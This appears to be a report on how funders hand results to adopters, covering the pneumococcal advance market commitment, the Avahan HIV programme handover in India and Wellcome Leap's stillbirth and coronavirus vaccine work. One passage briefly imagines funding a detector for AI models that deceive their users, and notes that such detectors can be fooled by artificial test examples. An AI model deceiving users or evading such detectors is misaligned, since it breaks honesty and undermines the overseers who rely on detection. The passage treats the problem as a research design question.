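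WHO advises every country in the belt to add MenFive to its routine programme. Preventive campaigns would probably do more good than outbreak response, which starts only after people have fallen ill. Niger held the first nationwide preventive campaign in 2025. By July 2026 five more applications had arrived, but Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026) warns that tight budgets may limit further campaigns and so increase the risk of outbreaks. In the first five months of 2026 Gavi approved eight requests for help with meningitis outbreaks.

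In December 2025 Gavi's board approved a list of vaccines with guaranteed funding for 2026 to 2030, set out in its *Review of Decisions* (2025). The list includes pneumococcal vaccines but not meningococcal ones. A country that wants a MenFive campaign will apparently have to fund it from the discretionary part of its vaccine budget, where it competes with malaria vaccines, among others. Gavi's meningitis lead told Geddes that funding constraints "severely limit" Gavi's ability to repeat the success against group A. MenFive has a willing manufacturer, official approval and good early evidence, but not enough funding.

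### Why a promise to buy has to be binding

In the meningitis project, a charity paid for research and hoped that others would pay for the doses. Under a purchase commitment, which economists usually call an advance market commitment, donors pay nothing until a company delivers a product that meets an agreed standard. The company therefore bears the risk that the research or the factory will fail. Pinsent (2024), in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, describes it as a way to create a financial incentive where an important product has no natural commercial market.

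The promise has to be binding because buyers have a reason to go back on it. A company might consider building a $300 million factory for a vaccine that would then cost $3 a dose to make, because a donor says it will pay $5. Once the factory exists, the donor can offer $3.10, and the company is better off accepting than leaving the factory idle. The donor may even have good motives, since a lower price lets it vaccinate more children. But the company can foresee this, so it doesn't build the factory and the children don't get the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a contract signed before construction removes it.

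A high price may repay the company's investment, but poor countries won't be able to afford the vaccine once the donors' money runs out. The pneumococcal contract dealt with this by splitting the payment. Companies would get a generous top-up on their early doses to help them recover the cost of expanding production. In return, they had to keep supplying the vaccine for years at or below a fixed price.

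### The pneumococcal contract in numbers

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia, meningitis and other infections, and in 2003 WHO estimated that they killed more than a million children a year. A conjugate vaccine had been on sale since 2000. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains that the vaccine was expensive and that its complex manufacturing process suited rich countries.

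In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a purchase commitment. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* lists $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia and $50 million each from Norway and the foundation. The foundation pledged one thirtieth of the total. The World Bank collected and held the money, Gavi forecast how many doses countries would want, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, invited companies to make supply offers. The main legal agreement dates from June 2009.

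The contract set a target of 200 million doses a year by 2015, and a company that pledged to supply a certain share of this target would earn the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. This rewarded companies for building capacity and prevented a small supplier that arrived first from taking all the money.

GSK, the British drug company, signed a provisional agreement in March 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year for up to ten years from January 2012. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives its share of the fund as 15% and its long-run price as $3.50 a dose. The terms work out as follows:

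- GSK's share of the target: 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15%
- Its share of the fund: 15% × $1.5 billion = $225 million
- The number of doses with a $3.50 top-up: $225 million ÷ $3.50 ≈ 64 million

GSK would receive $7 for each of those 64 million doses, the ordinary $3.50 plus the top-up. These doses are about 21% of the 300 million it pledged over ten years, or slightly more than two years of full supply. The remaining doses would bring in at most $3.50 each. If countries ordered all 300 million doses and paid that maximum for the remainder, GSK would receive about $1.28 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. Pfizer made the same pledge of 30 million doses a year, BioPharm International reported.

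The companies had no guarantee of selling everything they pledged. They had to supply the smaller of the amount they had promised and the amount countries ordered, according to *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis*, which uses the scheme as a case study. Gavi's forecasts and its record of buying vaccines therefore mattered a great deal to a company deciding whether to build.

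The $1.5 billion was also the smaller part of the cost. Ten years of supply at the full target would cost $7 billion at $3.50 a dose, before any top-up. Gavi and the countries had to pay that $3.50, with the countries contributing at least 20 cents a dose, depending on their income. Pneumococcal vaccines took up about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending between 2016 and 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*. The donors' promise of a temporary top-up was credible largely because a permanent buyer already existed.

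### Did the donors get good value?

Poor countries received the newer pneumococcal vaccines unusually quickly. In the scheme's first three years, about twice as many rich countries as poor ones were using them, compared with nearly nine times as many for the first-generation vaccine. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. In countries supported by Gavi, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no purchase commitment. Kremer was not a disinterested reviewer, since he had been one of the main advocates of such commitments.

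These results show that the vaccine was well worth buying. They are weaker evidence of what the purchase commitment achieved, because Gavi might have bought many of the same doses through ordinary long-term contracts. The comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi also paid for, helps, but the two vaccines had different manufacturers and supply problems. No similar group of countries went without the commitment, so its separate effect is uncertain.

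Critics point out that the commitment can't have done much to encourage invention, because GSK and Pfizer brought their vaccines to market shortly before the scheme launched in 2009 and must have begun developing them many years earlier. This seems right, and it means the pneumococcal scheme doesn't prove that a promise of future sales can lead to a new vaccine. But a company with a finished vaccine may still build too little capacity to supply poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder argue that a commitment for a product close to market should concentrate on capacity, as this one did by tying each company's share to its promised supply. Even so, the scheme's record on capacity is mixed, because supply at times fell short of demand.

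The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which buys vaccines and campaigns for lower prices, argues that donors paid too much. It says the $3.50 price ceiling could have been lower if manufacturers had disclosed more about their costs and if more people with experience of economics or the vaccine industry had helped to set it (MSF, 2020). The two companies then cut their prices by only about 15% over the decade. *Public Health Value of a Hypothetical Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine (PCV) Introduction* reports a fall from $3.40 in 2013 to $2.90 in 2019.

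The donors argue that a ceiling set too low might have attracted no suppliers, as the meningitis project found when it asked for 50 cents. They also had to choose a price without knowing the companies' costs. This is a reasonable defence of some overpayment in 2009, but it doesn't explain why the price fell so slowly afterwards.

Weak competition probably explains why the price fell so slowly. Until 2019 only GSK and Pfizer had prequalified vaccines, so Gavi couldn't threaten to buy elsewhere. In June 2020 the Serum Institute agreed to supply ten million doses a year at $2 each, 43% below the original ceiling. That was 90 cents less than the established price, which GSK and Pfizer had lowered by only 60 cents in ten years. Gavi (2020) announced that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do".

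The purchase commitment deserves some credit for this. It had kept part of the fund for companies that arrived later, and MSF (2020) noted that the Serum Institute received $75 million of the remaining $262 million. That is 5% of the original fund for 5% of the target, as the formula requires. But Kulkarni and colleagues write that the expertise the Serum Institute gained from MenAfriVac also helped it develop pneumococcal vaccines. A research grant for a different disease therefore led to some of the competition that the purchase commitment had failed to produce for ten years.

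### Results that fit a contract

Donors writing a purchase commitment have to describe the product well enough for a company to invest based on the description. For the pneumococcal vaccines, WHO experts set the minimum characteristics and an independent committee decided whether each product met them. This was possible because similar vaccines already existed. Scientists knew which strains to cover and how to measure the immune response, regulators could check quality, and a dose was an obvious unit of payment.

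Purchase commitments are harder to design for products at an early stage of development. *Impact of Switch Options on the Economics of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* recounts that the early advocates hoped such commitments would also work for early-stage malaria, HIV and tuberculosis vaccines. A contract for such a vaccine might last fifteen years, and the donors would have to decide now how much protection is enough. Too strict a standard would rule out a useful vaccine that falls slightly short, while the donors may have to pay for a poor one if the standard is too loose. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for tuberculosis drugs, tries to avoid an all-or-nothing standard by adjusting the price to how much of the specification a treatment meets. It would also let the countries that pay decide what they want, with expert advice. This makes the contract more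 flexible, but it gives the parties more to argue about after a company has spent its money.

Purchase commitments for AI safety seem to have received little serious development so far, and most results in the field would be hard to specify in such a commitment. Suppose a donor promised to pay for a method that detects when an AI model is deceiving its users. Researchers could train models to deceive and require the method to catch 95% of the lies. But a method might meet that standard by detecting some quirk of the artificial examples, and then fail on a model that had learned to deceive in another way. Even a good method might stop working when companies changed how they trained their models. Software also has no natural equivalent of a dose, because another copy costs almost nothing to make.

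Hardware would be a better fit. A donor could promise to top up the price of the first 10,000 tamper-resistant devices that let an inspector check what the chips in a data centre are being used for. The devices can be counted, manufacturing them requires substantial investment, and hired attackers could test them, as the red team tested DARPA's helicopter, before the donor paid anything. The donor would still need someone to keep buying the devices after the top-up ended, and AI safety has no permanent buyer comparable to Gavi.

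## Avahan: handing an HIV programme to the Indian government

The Gates Foundation handed Avahan, its HIV-prevention programme in India, over to the Indian government between 2009 and 2013. The handover is unusually well documented because researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Amaltas, an Indian consultancy, followed it as it happened. A service like Avahan is harder to pass on than a licensed vaccine, because it depends on what staff do each day, and that can change when someone else starts paying them. A factory can keep making a vaccine long after the charity that paid for its development has left.

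### What the foundation had built

The foundation launched Avahan in 2003 in six Indian states with high rates of HIV. *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015) describes about 200 local projects in more than 600 towns. The projects served some 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs. They hired "peer educators", mostly from these groups, to give advice and hand out condoms. The projects also treated sexually transmitted infections, ran social events and sent help when someone was arrested or attacked. In each state, the foundation paid a large organisation, known as the state lead partner, which paid and supported small local organisations to run the projects.

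Avahan probably prevented many HIV infections. In *Assessment of population-level effect of Avahan, an HIV-prevention initiative in India*, Ng, Gakidou and colleagues (2011) estimated that it had prevented about 100,000 by 2008, though their 95% confidence interval ran from 26,000 to 208,000 and they found a clear effect in only three of the six states. The foundation also paid for this study. The researchers had to rely on HIV test results from antenatal clinics because the foundation hadn't introduced Avahan in a random order, which would have left comparable districts without it for a time. They also couldn't tell which parts of the programme had worked, so when budgets later shrank, nobody could show which activities were safe to cut.

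### An adopter that already ran similar projects

India's National AIDS Control Organisation (NACO), part of the health ministry, was about as well suited to take over Avahan as any adopter could be. By 2009 the government was already funding and managing about 1,200 projects of the same type. Its AIDS programme for 2007 to 2012 had a budget of $2.5 billion, including more than $500 million for the groups Avahan served. NACO therefore had the money, the authority and an existing use for the service, like a procurement customer. Avahan's staff had also helped write the guidelines for the government's projects, so the two programmes had become more alike before the handover began.

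The foundation and its partners were discussing the handover by 2005, two years after the launch. In 2006 they signed a memorandum with the government that committed both sides to the handover, and in 2009 they signed a second that set the dates and divided the responsibilities. State AIDS agencies would replace the lead partners as managers. Mostly the same local organisations would continue the work, but under government contracts.

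The foundation had provided $258 million for Avahan up to 2008. Ng and colleagues report that in 2009 it announced another $80 million, nearly a third as much, to support the move into the government's programme. Some of this presumably kept projects running while they waited to be transferred. A charity that budgets only for the programme itself would have had no money left for this stage.

Indian officials still had doubts about the cost. Outlook India's *Exiting All Windows* quotes Aradhana Johri, a joint secretary in the health ministry, as saying the intensity of Avahan's work had "a lot of richness which is not replicable". Johri also pointed out that different organisations charged different amounts for the same kind of project. According to the magazine, an information officer at Avahan was said to earn between 75,000 and 150,000 rupees a month, while someone of the same grade at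 NACO earned 25,000 to 40,000. The head of the United Nations AIDS programme in India thought Avahan should stay a little longer.

The article is hostile, and many of its complaints come from unnamed activists. It also puts Avahan's cost at $45 per person a year, about half of what international guidelines suggested for such groups in Asia. By a rough calculation from Ng and colleagues, Avahan spent about as much per infection prevented as the public programme did in Andhra Pradesh, one of the six states. Avahan may well have been good value, but it paid salaries and ran activities that the government's budget rules didn't allow. The two sides changed the projects to fit the rules, usually before the handover.

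### Three rounds

The foundation handed over the projects in three rounds, each larger than the last. The table draws on the main evaluation and on *Management practices to support donor transition* (Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015), a companion study of how the partners managed the handover.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Start of preparation | 1–3 months before | about 6 months before | about 9 months before |
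| Reserve supplies | none planned | in two states | for all projects |
| Lead partner's role afterwards | not agreed | agreed in advance | standard agreement |
| Project managers who said it went smoothly | no survey | 79% | 93% |

The first round went badly. The handover was due in April 2009, but many government contracts arrived months later, and projects meanwhile ran short of money and condoms. Some peer educators learned of the change only when the refreshments stopped. In one state, the AIDS agency told the lead partner to stop working with the projects it had just handed over, so the projects lost their old source of help before the new one was working properly. NACO had inspected the projects beforehand, and an official in Karnataka recalled some of the reports as "pretty depressing". Another official resented hearing project staff compare the handover to an arranged marriage.

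A project with no contract can't pay its staff, even if it was working well a month earlier. A government official in Karnataka later said everyone had expected the state simply to take over a working programme, with some changes to the clinics. The mistake was understandable, because the same people were going to do the same work in the same towns.

The two years before the next round gave the partners time to change their approach. Each lead partner hired a "transition manager" for the handover, the foundation appointed another at national level, and the budget now had money set aside for the work. By 2012 they had a standard timetable. A year before a handover, the lead partner and the state agency agreed a step-by-step plan, and the projects began to move to the government's budgets and staffing rules, then adopted its reporting system. Three to six months before, the two sides visited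 projects together to decide which were ready. Shortly before the handover, they signed an agreement on what help the lead partner would continue to give. Afterwards, the lead partner and the state's technical staff made joint visits every month.

Much of this preparation involved making the projects cheaper and simpler while the foundation could still help. One lead partner in Maharashtra cut salaries to the government's level in March 2010, two years before handing over its projects. It feared that many staff would leave, but fewer did than it expected. Cutting salaries early also gave it two years to replace anyone who left.

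The companion study suggests that the poor first round may have helped, because going ahead without adequate preparation convinced the foundation's partners that it would keep to its dates. That is plausible, but the foundation could take that risk only because the round contained a tenth of the projects. Some participants thought the last round was too big and that more projects should have been handed over in the second. One lead partner's representative said that however much you plan, a transition brings something you didn't plan for.

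A three-year research programme would struggle to copy this timetable, because the handover alone took about four years. But it could hand over one site or component early, while its staff are still there to see what goes wrong.

### How the evaluators studied it

The evaluators surveyed 80 projects in the four southern states shortly before handover, including all 27 from the 2011 round and 53 of the 155 from 2012. They returned to 70 about a year later, after some projects had merged, split, closed or been delayed. Project managers answered both surveys. The evaluators also carried out 15 detailed case studies, with 83 interviews and 45 group discussions, and revisited a few of these projects one to three years later. The foundation commissioned the evaluation only in 2009, too late to survey the first round, so the evidence on that round comes from four case studies.

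The team describes its evaluation as independent. One co-author of the main paper worked for the government's AIDS department, which was taking over the programme, but the paper reports plenty that reflects badly on the government.

### What survived

The core service held up for at least six months after handover. In the projects with usable records, peer educators continued to reach roughly three quarters of the people on their lists each month and gave out about 38 condoms per person. Contacts dipped slightly in the first month, but there was no lasting decline.

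Other parts of the programme changed a lot. The handover reduced the budgets of 63% of the projects, which cut pay, travel money and events. About 30% had run out of condoms or medicines at some point within a few months, and fewer than half said they never had cash-flow problems. More than half of the managers found the government less flexible than Avahan, particularly about moving money between budget lines or carrying it into the next year, and none found it more flexible.

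Community work suffered most. Avahan had tried to help sex workers and the other groups organise themselves and eventually run their own projects. State AIDS agencies had little or no budget for this and didn't feel equipped to do it. A year after handover, only 64% of the community groups from the 2011 round and 45% of those from 2012 had found another source of income. The government also missed its target of having community organisations lead half of its projects.

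This outcome is called partial survival, meaning that the core service continues while other parts of the programme shrink or disappear. The government had a budget for Avahan's condoms and peer educators and a duty to provide them. It had also agreed to take over the community work, but that work had no real adopter. A single agreement covering a whole programme can therefore make it hard to see that one part has no adopter.

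The coverage figures also need some care, because projects were still getting help from the lead partners under twelve-month agreements, and those in the 2012 round had started with reserves of money and supplies. Six months of steady coverage shows that the service survived the change of owner, but not how well it would do once the foundation's help had run out. A count of condoms also doesn't show whether people used them. In one group discussion in Karnataka, men and transgender people complained that the government's condoms smelled and broke, and one participant said that people no longer used them as they had before.

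### Why managers and community members disagreed

Most project managers who noticed changes in supervision, guidelines or the use of data thought they were improvements. They found the guidelines clearer and the supervision of peer educators closer. The people who used the projects were often much less happy. *From me to HIV* (Rodríguez, Tripathi and colleagues) draws on the case studies to describe the handover from their side. Many felt that projects that had once been about them were now only about HIV.

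Before the handover, a sex worker could visit a project for general health care, and sometimes bring a sick child. Projects held dances and festivals, some had hair salons, and some held baby showers for transgender people, who rarely had other safe places to celebrate. Afterwards the government sent people to public clinics for HIV-related care and dropped most of the other services and events. Some peer educators now had targets for HIV tests, and felt they were pressing people to be tested every six months while having less to offer them. Projects had also served tea and snacks, which cost very little, but people saw them as a sign of respect and resented losing them.

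Peer educators were in an awkward position because they were both staff and members of the community. Few could meet the government's new literacy requirements, and some outreach workers lost their rank as a result. Because the travel allowance was fixed, those in rural districts paid for some journeys out of their reduced salaries.

Some changes were for the better. Many people liked using the same clinics as everyone else, and a group of sex workers in Karnataka said that staff who had once looked down on them now offered them a seat. Others feared that neighbours would see them there and guess why they had come. Transgender people found it particularly hard to go unnoticed. By the time the researchers returned, some of these worries had faded and few problems had worsened. Help during police raids and violent incidents continued, with support from the lead partners or community organisations,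 and people in three of the four states reported less police harassment.

Managers and community members were largely judging different things. A manager saw a more orderly programme, while a sex worker might see that the clinic no longer treated her son. Managers may also have been reluctant to criticise the agency that now held their contracts. But they were willing to complain about money and flexibility, so reluctance probably explains only part of the difference between the two groups' views.

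A funder that surveyed only the managers would have concluded that the handover had gone very well. The adopter's staff can say whether a result fits their procedures, but the people who use it are more likely to notice what was lost.

### Did preparation make the difference?

The partners in the 2012 round had prepared for nine months instead of one to three. The evaluators think preparation helped the round go well, but say that their design can't prove it. They checked whether the projects were performing adequately after handover, but had no comparison group that had gone through the same change unprepared. They had hoped to compare Avahan's projects with the government's own, but the government showed little interest in the evaluation and they couldn't get the necessary data.

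Preparation became longer between 2009 and 2012, but over the same period the two sides also came to trust each other and the state agencies gained more experience of taking over projects. Any one of these changes might have made the later round smoother. The foundation's own account, *How the Avahan HIV prevention program transitioned from the Gates Foundation* (Sgaier, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2013), recommends early planning with the government, a budget for support afterwards and a handover in phases. This is sensible advice, but it comes from a single programme whose managers used all of these measures at once, so their effects can't be separated.

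The 2016 follow-up, *The Avahan Transition*, got somewhat closer to an answer by comparing projects with one another. The researchers scored each project's readiness on 15 questions worth up to two points each. They asked, for example, whether the project had adopted the government's budget rules, whether its staff knew about the handover and whether it had links with government clinics. After the handover, each extra point was associated with a contact rate about 2.5 percentage points higher, and readier projects also did better relative to their own earlier performance.

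This is the best evidence that preparation matters, but it is fairly weak. The researchers had contact data for only 55 projects. They controlled for differences between states, rounds and types of organisation, but not for how well each project was managed. A capable manager would probably have prepared better and maintained the service better, even if preparation had no effect. One of the 15 questions asked how many people the project was already reaching, so the score partly measured the outcome it was supposed to predict.

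Readiness didn't predict whether a project kept Avahan's way of working, such as flexible management and oversight by community members. This may be because these practices were measured poorly. In *Monitoring and Evaluating Transition and Sustainability of Donor-Funded Programs*, an earlier reflection on the evaluation's methods, Bennett, Ozawa and colleagues (2015) were confident about the readiness scores but unsure about this second measure. A simpler explanation is that preparing for the handover required a project to replace some of Avahan's methods with the government's. For instance, it gave up Avahan's reliable supply chain and joined a public one that sometimes ran out of supplies.

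### After the handover

After the last projects moved, the foundation paid for a third phase, from 2014 to 2017, that concentrated on the community organisations. *Community Organization Membership, Financial Security, and Social Protection among Female Sex Workers* describes help desks that these organisations set up so that sex workers could obtain bank accounts, ration cards and other benefits. The phase was also meant to teach the organisations to manage programmes and raise their own money. It was in effect bridge funding for the part of Avahan that the government hadn't really adopted, and it began only after the evaluators and the foundation had seen that part weaken.

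There is little evidence from later years. The follow-up survey took place at most 18 months after handover, and the evaluators warned that the projects were still changing. One community organisation that Avahan supported early on, Ashodaya Samithi in Mysore, was still working with sex workers years later. *Sex Worker Community-led Interventions Interrupt Sexually Transmitted Infection/Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* divides its history into a start-up phase, a period of consolidation and a more recent "program interruption and recovery". But Ashodaya was unusually strong, and others copied its model, so its history isn't evidence of what happened to ordinary projects.

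### How often health programmes outlive their funding

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often health programmes continue after their funding ends. Published estimates differ widely, largely because researchers count different things. *Program sustainability post PEPFAR direct service support in the Western Cape* cites estimates that at least 40 to 50% of social programmes collapse within a year. It also cites a finding that funders evaluate only about 1% of development projects after funding ends, which makes any general rate hard to believe.

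Ilesanmi and Afolabi (2022), in *Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa*, give a much more encouraging figure. Seven of the nine studies they reviewed (78%) reported that the programme had continued. But in at least two of the seven, researchers assessed the programme in the same year the project ended, when it had hardly had time to collapse. Nine studies are also too few to establish a general rate.

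The most useful review is older and covers many kinds of health programme, including ones in rich countries. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012) examined 125 studies and found that programmes more often survived in part than as a whole. It gave no overall rate because the studies varied so much, and most didn't define what it meant for a programme to last. Close to half relied on self-reports. Where independent observers checked individual doctors, therapists or other staff, fewer than half were still delivering the programme to a high standard. Self-reports may therefore make survival look more complete than it is.

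*Managing transitions from external assistance* (Shroff, Sparkes and colleagues, 2024), a more recent comparison of nine donor-funded health initiatives in China, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Uganda, supports the same conclusion. Four initiatives largely kept up their coverage, four did so in part and one failed. The successful ones tended to have a clear timetable and to use the country's existing clinics and supply systems rather than separate ones. Nine cases are too few to establish which of these factors mattered most, and a government keen on a programme may be more likely to supply all of them.

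Exit plans are popular, but there is little evidence that they work. Milenova, Thusini and colleagues (2025), in *Exit strategies for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed 22 studies, including one of Avahan, and identified eight common ingredients, such as stable resources and local champions. They excluded programmes that had no plan for lasting beyond their funding, and they didn't collect data on outcomes. The review is a good guide to what planners do, but it can't show whether programmes with a plan last longer than those without one.

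Two American-funded programmes in Uganda offer a more direct comparison, because the same government inherited both. One improved care for mothers and newborn babies in the west of the country and ended in 2016. The other provided HIV services in the east until PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS programme, withdrew between 2015 and 2017 from districts with fewer cases. *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* (Zakumumpa, Ssegujja and colleagues, 2026) found, from interviews with about 100 officials and health workers, that the gains in maternal care had lasted better than those in HIV services.

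The government had put the extra nurses and midwives on its own payroll, but hadn't done the same for the HIV programme's data managers and counsellors. This wasn't the only reason the maternal programme fared better. Everyone had understood that the maternal programme would end, whereas PEPFAR's support had seemed open-ended. The government also cared more about maternal health, and other donors stepped in to support it. In 2020, as the HIV situation worsened, PEPFAR reversed the policy under which it had left the eastern districts.

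## Wellcome Leap: handovers to a product developer, a vaccine funder and a second programme

Avahan passed to a government that already ran similar projects and had a budget for them. Wellcome Leap, which uses private money to run ARPA-style health programmes, had no such adopter waiting for its best-documented results. A non-profit that develops medical products took some of them, and an international vaccine funder took another. Leap is also continuing part of its stillbirth research in a second programme that it partly funds.

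Wellcome Leap counts 18 programmes in six years, most with about $50 million each, and lists six as completed. Its money comes almost entirely from the Wellcome Trust. According to ProPublica's *Wellcome Leap Inc*, a summary of Leap's tax filings, it spent $155.8 million in the year to September 2024 and took in $0.8 million. Wellcome had by then approved a further award that runs until November 2030. In the funding request, which appears in 360Giving's *Additional Funding to Main Award*, Leap asked for five years of support to "steady operations". Because Leap outlasts its programmes, which are designed to run for about three years, it can return to a promising result, as it has done with stillbirth.

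### A blood test for complications in pregnancy

In 2022, Leap launched In Utero, a $50 million programme that aimed to halve stillbirths by detecting complications during pregnancy. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found new markers in the mother's blood for restricted growth of the baby, diabetes in pregnancy, and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder that involves high blood pressure. A team at the University of Edinburgh worked on imaging the retina to detect conditions that affect the blood vessels, such as pre-eclampsia.

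Most public information about the results comes from the funder. In its press releases, Wellcome Leap (2026) describes evidence, first announced in September 2025, that a blood test could predict the three conditions with more than 80% accuracy as early as 12 weeks into pregnancy.

A midwife would need to know more than a test's accuracy. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 pregnant women will develop pre-eclampsia. A test that cleared all 1,000 would be 95% accurate but useless. A test that caught 80% of the women who will fall ill, and correctly cleared 80% of the others, would flag 40 of the 50 but also 190 healthy women. Only about one in six of the women it flagged would develop the condition. That may be acceptable if the next step is an extra blood-pressure check, but much less so if it's a day's journey to a hospital.

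Prediction also has to lead to treatment that works. MedCity News' *Wellcome Leap, Medicines360 Partner to Advance Pregnancy and Stillbirth Risk Tools* (2026) reported that the complications the tests look for are linked to about half of all stillbirths. To reach In Utero's goal by themselves, the tests would have to catch every case and treatment would have to succeed every time. If the tests caught 80% of cases and treatment saved half of those babies, stillbirths would fall by 20% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). That would still be a great achievement. Leap cites a 2025 study in JAMA that found that 30% of US stillbirths occur in pregnancies with no known risk factor, so doctors currently have no warning of them.

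### What Medicines360 took over

In January 2026 Medicines360 (2026), a non-profit that develops health products for women, announced that it had acquired worldwide licensing rights to the Cambridge blood markers and the Edinburgh imaging. Its chief executive, Andrea Olariu, spoke of taking them "from the discovery stage through development". The $50 million programme had therefore produced promising discoveries but no tests that a clinic could order. Leap confirmed that no regulator, in the US or elsewhere, had approved or cleared the technologies.

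The agreement does give them a clear owner. A university laboratory is rarely equipped to turn a set of blood markers into a product, apply for approval and find a manufacturer. Medicines360 also says it wants to make the products available to all women from the first day, which a company seeking the highest price might not want to do. Some of the scientists had not moved on to other work. Two Cambridge researchers attended Leap's showcase in San Francisco that month, according to the university's MRC Biostatistics Unit.

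Medicines360 didn't have all the money it needed, though. When Wellcome Leap announced the partnership, it said both organisations were seeking additional funders. They hoped to bring the tests to market in years rather than decades but gave no date. When the Serum Institute took on the meningitis vaccine, a charity was already paying for the clinical trials and the two sides were agreeing a price and a volume. Medicines360 has to raise money for the development work before it can find out whether health systems will pay for the tests. If its licences are exclusive and it can't raise the money, other developers would also be kept out.

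### Uzima: closing the gap or postponing it?

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, Leap and the Gates Foundation announced a new stillbirth programme called Uzima, a Swahili word for life and well-being. Each is contributing $50 million over the first three years, the same amount Leap committed to the whole of In Utero. The programme aims to show that selected countries can halve their stillbirth rates within a decade, starting in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost half of the world's nearly two million stillbirths a year happen.

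Uzima covers much more than the tests from In Utero. The organisers are also considering AI ultrasound, sensors for use during labour, software that helps health workers interpret warning signs, and services that guide women to care. More than 40% of stillbirths occur during labour, and Sassmannshausen (2026) notes in *New $100 Million Initiative To Halve Stillbirth Deaths* that timely emergency care and routine monitoring of the baby could prevent these deaths. The broader approach makes sense because a blood test at 12 weeks can't replace either of these.

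The organisers plan to choose a first package of tools by early 2027. Blood markers and eye imaging are among the candidates, but neither is certain to be included. Leap didn't mention Medicines360 when it announced Uzima, so it isn't clear how the two efforts will divide the work of developing the tests.

Uzima could close the adoption gap by producing evidence that In Utero couldn't. A health ministry will want to know whether the tools reduce stillbirths when ordinary staff use them in crowded clinics, and only a large demonstration in such clinics can show that. Leap and the foundation are inviting health ministers to help shape the programme before choosing the tools, so a minister can object early to a test that needs a refrigerator or a specialist. Avahan's managers learned how important such preparation is only after their first round of handovers went badly. Uzima also keeps attention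 and money on the problem while Medicines360 looks for funds.

Uzima may only postpone the question of who pays. Charities are funding both programmes, and neither has a long-term payer. Anita Zaidi, who leads the Gates Foundation's work on gender equality, said at the launch that the $100 million "is not going to be enough to scale" and that many other partners would have to join. Ghana's health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, said that a government's responsibility to its people shouldn't decline when outside money does. His statement is encouraging, but it isn't a budget commitment, and no country had officially joined at the time of the announcement.

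Follow-on money can also weaken the pressure a deadline is meant to create. A programme director who expects another grant can put off discussing who will pay afterwards, and a ministry has little reason to commit its own funds while two wealthy charities are paying. The question of who will pay would then return in about 2029, when more clinics might depend on the tools.

So far Uzima looks more like a way to postpone the funding gap than to close it, although the delay is probably worthwhile. It is bridge funding, but nobody has yet agreed to take over when it ends. Good evidence from three years of use would make it much easier to ask a ministry for money. The agreement with the first country should make it clearer whether Uzima can do more than postpone the gap. If the agreement specifies what share of the costs the ministry will pay after the third year, and from which budget, Uzima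 will have a real chance of closing the gap. If it only permits testing of the tools, the organisers will still have to find a payer.

### Mosaic-8: a handover with money attached

Leap had arranged what appears to be a much stronger handover in 2022, for mosaic-8, an experimental coronavirus vaccine. Pamela Bjorkman's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) designed it to protect against a family of SARS-like viruses, including ones that haven't yet infected humans. Leap paid for some of the work from its "seedling" budget, which supports individual projects outside the main programmes.

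The vaccine is a tiny protein particle with 60 attachment points, which carry fragments of the spike proteins of eight viruses in random order. The idea is that an immune cell responds most strongly if it recognises something that neighbouring fragments have in common. The body should then make antibodies against the parts that vary least between the viruses, and these antibodies should also work against related viruses not represented in the vaccine.

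Leap's money let the laboratory test this in monkeys. The researchers exposed vaccinated animals to the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus and to the original SARS virus, neither of which was represented in the vaccine, and found little or no infection. Bjorkman estimated that Leap's support had cut the work from two years to six months. *Science* published the study, so outside reviewers had examined it, which can't be said of the 80% figure for In Utero's blood test.

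On the day of publication, Leap announced that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, would provide up to $30 million. The money went to a consortium led by CPI, a British organisation that helps to develop new technologies. CEPI (2024) says the funding covers the vaccine's design, regulatory work, preclinical tests and a Phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people.

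Leap's headline described the Phase 1 trials as "initiated by CEPI", but they had yet to begin. The Oxford Vaccine Group, which was to lead the first one, said the consortium aimed to start in 2024, but that trial apparently still hadn't started by the spring of 2026. In February the Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) reported that the first was a different vaccine, GBP511. The institute developed the technology behind GBP511, so it isn't a neutral source, but it is unlikely to have missed a rival's trial. Two months later Cohen, Keeffe and colleagues (2026), including Bjorkman, described their latest work as a step "toward clinical development" in *mRNA delivery of mosaic-8 pan-sarbecovirus RBD vaccines elicits distinct antibody epitope signatures*.

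Manufacturing may explain part of the delay. Cohen and colleagues point out that a factory would have to make nine separate proteins for the original vaccine: the eight viral fragments and the particle that carries them. The laboratory later joined the fragments into two chains of four, reducing the components to three. The 2026 version uses mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body makes the fragments. In mice, it produced antibodies at least as broad as those from the protein version and a stronger response from T cells, another part of the immune system.

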